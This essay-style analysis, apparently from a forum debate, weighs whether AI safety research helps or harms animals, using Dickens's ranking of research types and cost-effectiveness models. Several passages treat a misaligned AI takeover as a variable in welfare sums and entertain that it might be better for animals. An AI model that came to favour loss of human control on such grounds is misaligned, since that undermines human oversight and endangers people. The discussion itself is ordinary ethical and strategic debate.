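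If better housing is only a hundredth as good as removal, the hedge costs $6,000, twice as much as saving the life. St Jules wasn't sure that cage-free campaigns help in the short run, because more hens die in cage-free systems. A donor who wants to hedge AI safety has no estimates as good as Pagw's.

### Choosing safety work that helps animals

She could instead look for safety work that also improves a human-controlled future for animals. Dickens reviewed 12 kinds of research with this in mind. He expects animals to do better if an AI learns to respect others' preferences in general, and worse if it learns to give users whatever they want at the moment.

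| Likely effect on non-humans | Kinds of research | Dickens's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Alignment theory; cooperation among many agents | A deep solution may need to include concern for all welfare |
| Somewhat good | Shaping models' character and written principles | Adding animals is easy, but may not affect a superintelligence |
| Neither | Containing AI systems; most tests for dangerous abilities; limiting how hard AI pursues its goals | Little direct connection with animals |
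| Unclear | Reading models' internal workings; using AI to supervise AI; honesty; filtering training data; AI that is safe by design | Some of these tools could help companies remove an AI's concern for animals |
| Bad | Training models on users' preferences | Users dislike unprompted remarks about animals |

Dickens isn't an alignment researcher, and he gives all of today's research combined less than a 5% chance of solving alignment, so he suspects the ranking won't matter much. Moving researchers towards work that is better for animals could also make them less likely to solve alignment at all. Another forum user asked for projects that would both help animals and be among the best ways to prevent human extinction, but doubted there were any.

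The ranking compares human-controlled futures with each other. To know whether a project is good for animals overall, we also have to count its effect on the risk of takeover. If it lowers that risk from *q* to *q* − *d* and raises *H* by *h*, expected animal welfare changes by:

*dD* + (1 − *q* + *d*)*h*

Suppose *D* is −24, *q* is 0.4 and the project lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Animals lose 0.024 units because humans are more likely to stay in control, and an *h* of only about 0.04 makes up for this loss. In the agnostic's worst case, where *D* is −36, *h* has to be about 0.06. So even someone with the negative verdict can support a safety project for animals' sake if it makes a human-controlled future slightly kinder to them.

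### Aligning AI to animals

Aidan Kankyoku, whom Tremlett quoted in the discussion thread, asked whether animal advocates should work on AI specifically for animals or trust ordinary alignment to take care of them. Xia (2025), in *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion*, gives a reason to work on AI specifically for animals. Suppose there is a 5% chance of doom, a 5% chance of a future that is wonderful for everyone, and a 90% chance of one that is fine for humans but bad for animals. Ordinary safety work concentrates on doom. If both problems are equally easy to work on, putting doom first makes sense only for someone who thinks it is more than 18 times as bad as the future that is bad for animals. A person with the negative verdict doesn't think doom is worse for animals at all, so for animals' sake she should work on preventing that future instead.

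In *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, Dickens (2026) tried to calculate whether money is better spent on aligning AI to animals or on solving alignment in general. In his model, work on aligning AI to animals helps only if researchers solve the general problem (a 12% chance, he estimates) and aligned AI wouldn't be good for animals anyway (30%). But he guesses that aligning AI to animals is 3 to 30 times cheaper than solving alignment. Almost nobody has spent money on it, and each dollar spent now might attract others, multiplying its effect by 1 to 10.

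In the model, animal-focused work does 2.7 times as much for animals per dollar as general alignment work, with a 90% interval from 0.34 to 7.9. If early spending attracts no further money, general alignment work does 1.5 times as much as animal-focused work. Dickens describes the choice as a close call.

Dickens's model also assumes much of what is in dispute here. He counts a takeover as neither good nor bad for animals. He thinks it would most likely be better for them than the status quo, because it would end wild animal suffering, but he doesn't know how to include this. Yet he expects aligned AI to be good for animals partly because it would put the Earth to other uses and so eliminate wild animals' suffering. He therefore counts the end of wildlife as good when an aligned AI causes it and as neutral when a misaligned one does.

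If we score a good future under aligned AI at 1, Dickens's bad future is about −0.05. With a 70% chance of the good future, human control is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.69, compared with 0 for a takeover. So *D* is positive by assumption, and a person with the negative verdict can't use the 2.7. If the bad future is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the good one is good, *D* is negative and general alignment work harms animals. Dickens allows that one could reasonably make the bad future 100 times as bad, because it might be full of wild animal suffering.

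His own first choice is to campaign for a pause in building superintelligence, which he thinks is better than further alignment research. Since the model doesn't show animal-focused work to be dramatically better than alignment research, he infers that a pause is better than animal-focused work too. That follows only if a pause beats alignment research by more than animal-focused work does, and he hasn't estimated how much better a pause is. A pause could also prolong animal farming.

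Nobody knows exactly which values an animal-friendly AI should have. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* suggests looking for the smallest and most general set that would make the future robustly good for animals. One contributor to the debate week warned that today's norms could become permanent before people understand invertebrates or wild animals. Claude models' scores on AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI treats animals' interests, jumped after Anthropic added animal welfare to Claude's constitution, but the same contributor was cautious about this encouraging result. An AI that runs a food company's supply chain may choose the cheapest farms without identifying an ethical question.

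### Whether agnosticism undermines the alternatives

Near-term work, such as the campaign against cages, seems to suit both positions. Someone who thinks AI safety is bad for animals can help them this way without wanting humans to lose control of AI, and an agnostic can do so without first working out how an AI takeover would affect animals.

But the +2 for the campaign was a placeholder that left out far-future effects. Better housing for hens changes the price of eggs, the use of land and perhaps how people think about animals, and some of those changes will last. If the agnostic suspends judgment about AI safety because its distant effects are too obscure, she can't assume that the campaign's distant effects are harmless.

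She can answer this if her agnosticism is about AI safety in particular. She may think that a takeover clearly affects whether wildlife survives and whether it spreads to other planets. A cage campaign, she may think, affects these things only in unsystematic ways, like the delays caused by helping an old lady across the road. This defence is less convincing for work on AI's values, which aims to change the far future. An AI that valued animals might relieve their suffering, or it might fill planets with them. So the "yes" in the third row of the earlier table is right only for work that we can expect to raise *H*.

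Research is a more plausible choice for the agnostic. Suppose a study would reveal whether *p* is 0.37 or 0.65 before she chooses between AI safety and the campaign. If it is 0.37, she funds the campaign, as she might have done without the study. If it is 0.65, she funds safety and gains 20 units instead of 2. The study can therefore gain her 18 units, and all she can lose is its cost. It is worth nothing to someone who is certain that *p* is below 0.55, though it is hard to see what could justify such certainty. The most useful studies would examine what small animals feel and how animals would live after a takeover. Dickens thinks the second subject needs its own research agenda.

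Even this calculation leaves out the unknown long-run effects of doing the research. Someone who is clueless about the far future in general has no impartial reason to prefer the study to the campaign, or either to doing nothing. She needs some other basis for acting, such as bracketing or a commitment to relieve suffering she can see.

If she counts only what she can foresee over the next few decades, AI safety becomes relevant again, because a takeover could happen within that time. She would then have to weigh the lives of billions of people against the suffering of the hens and fish they would go on farming, which requires a value for *k*.
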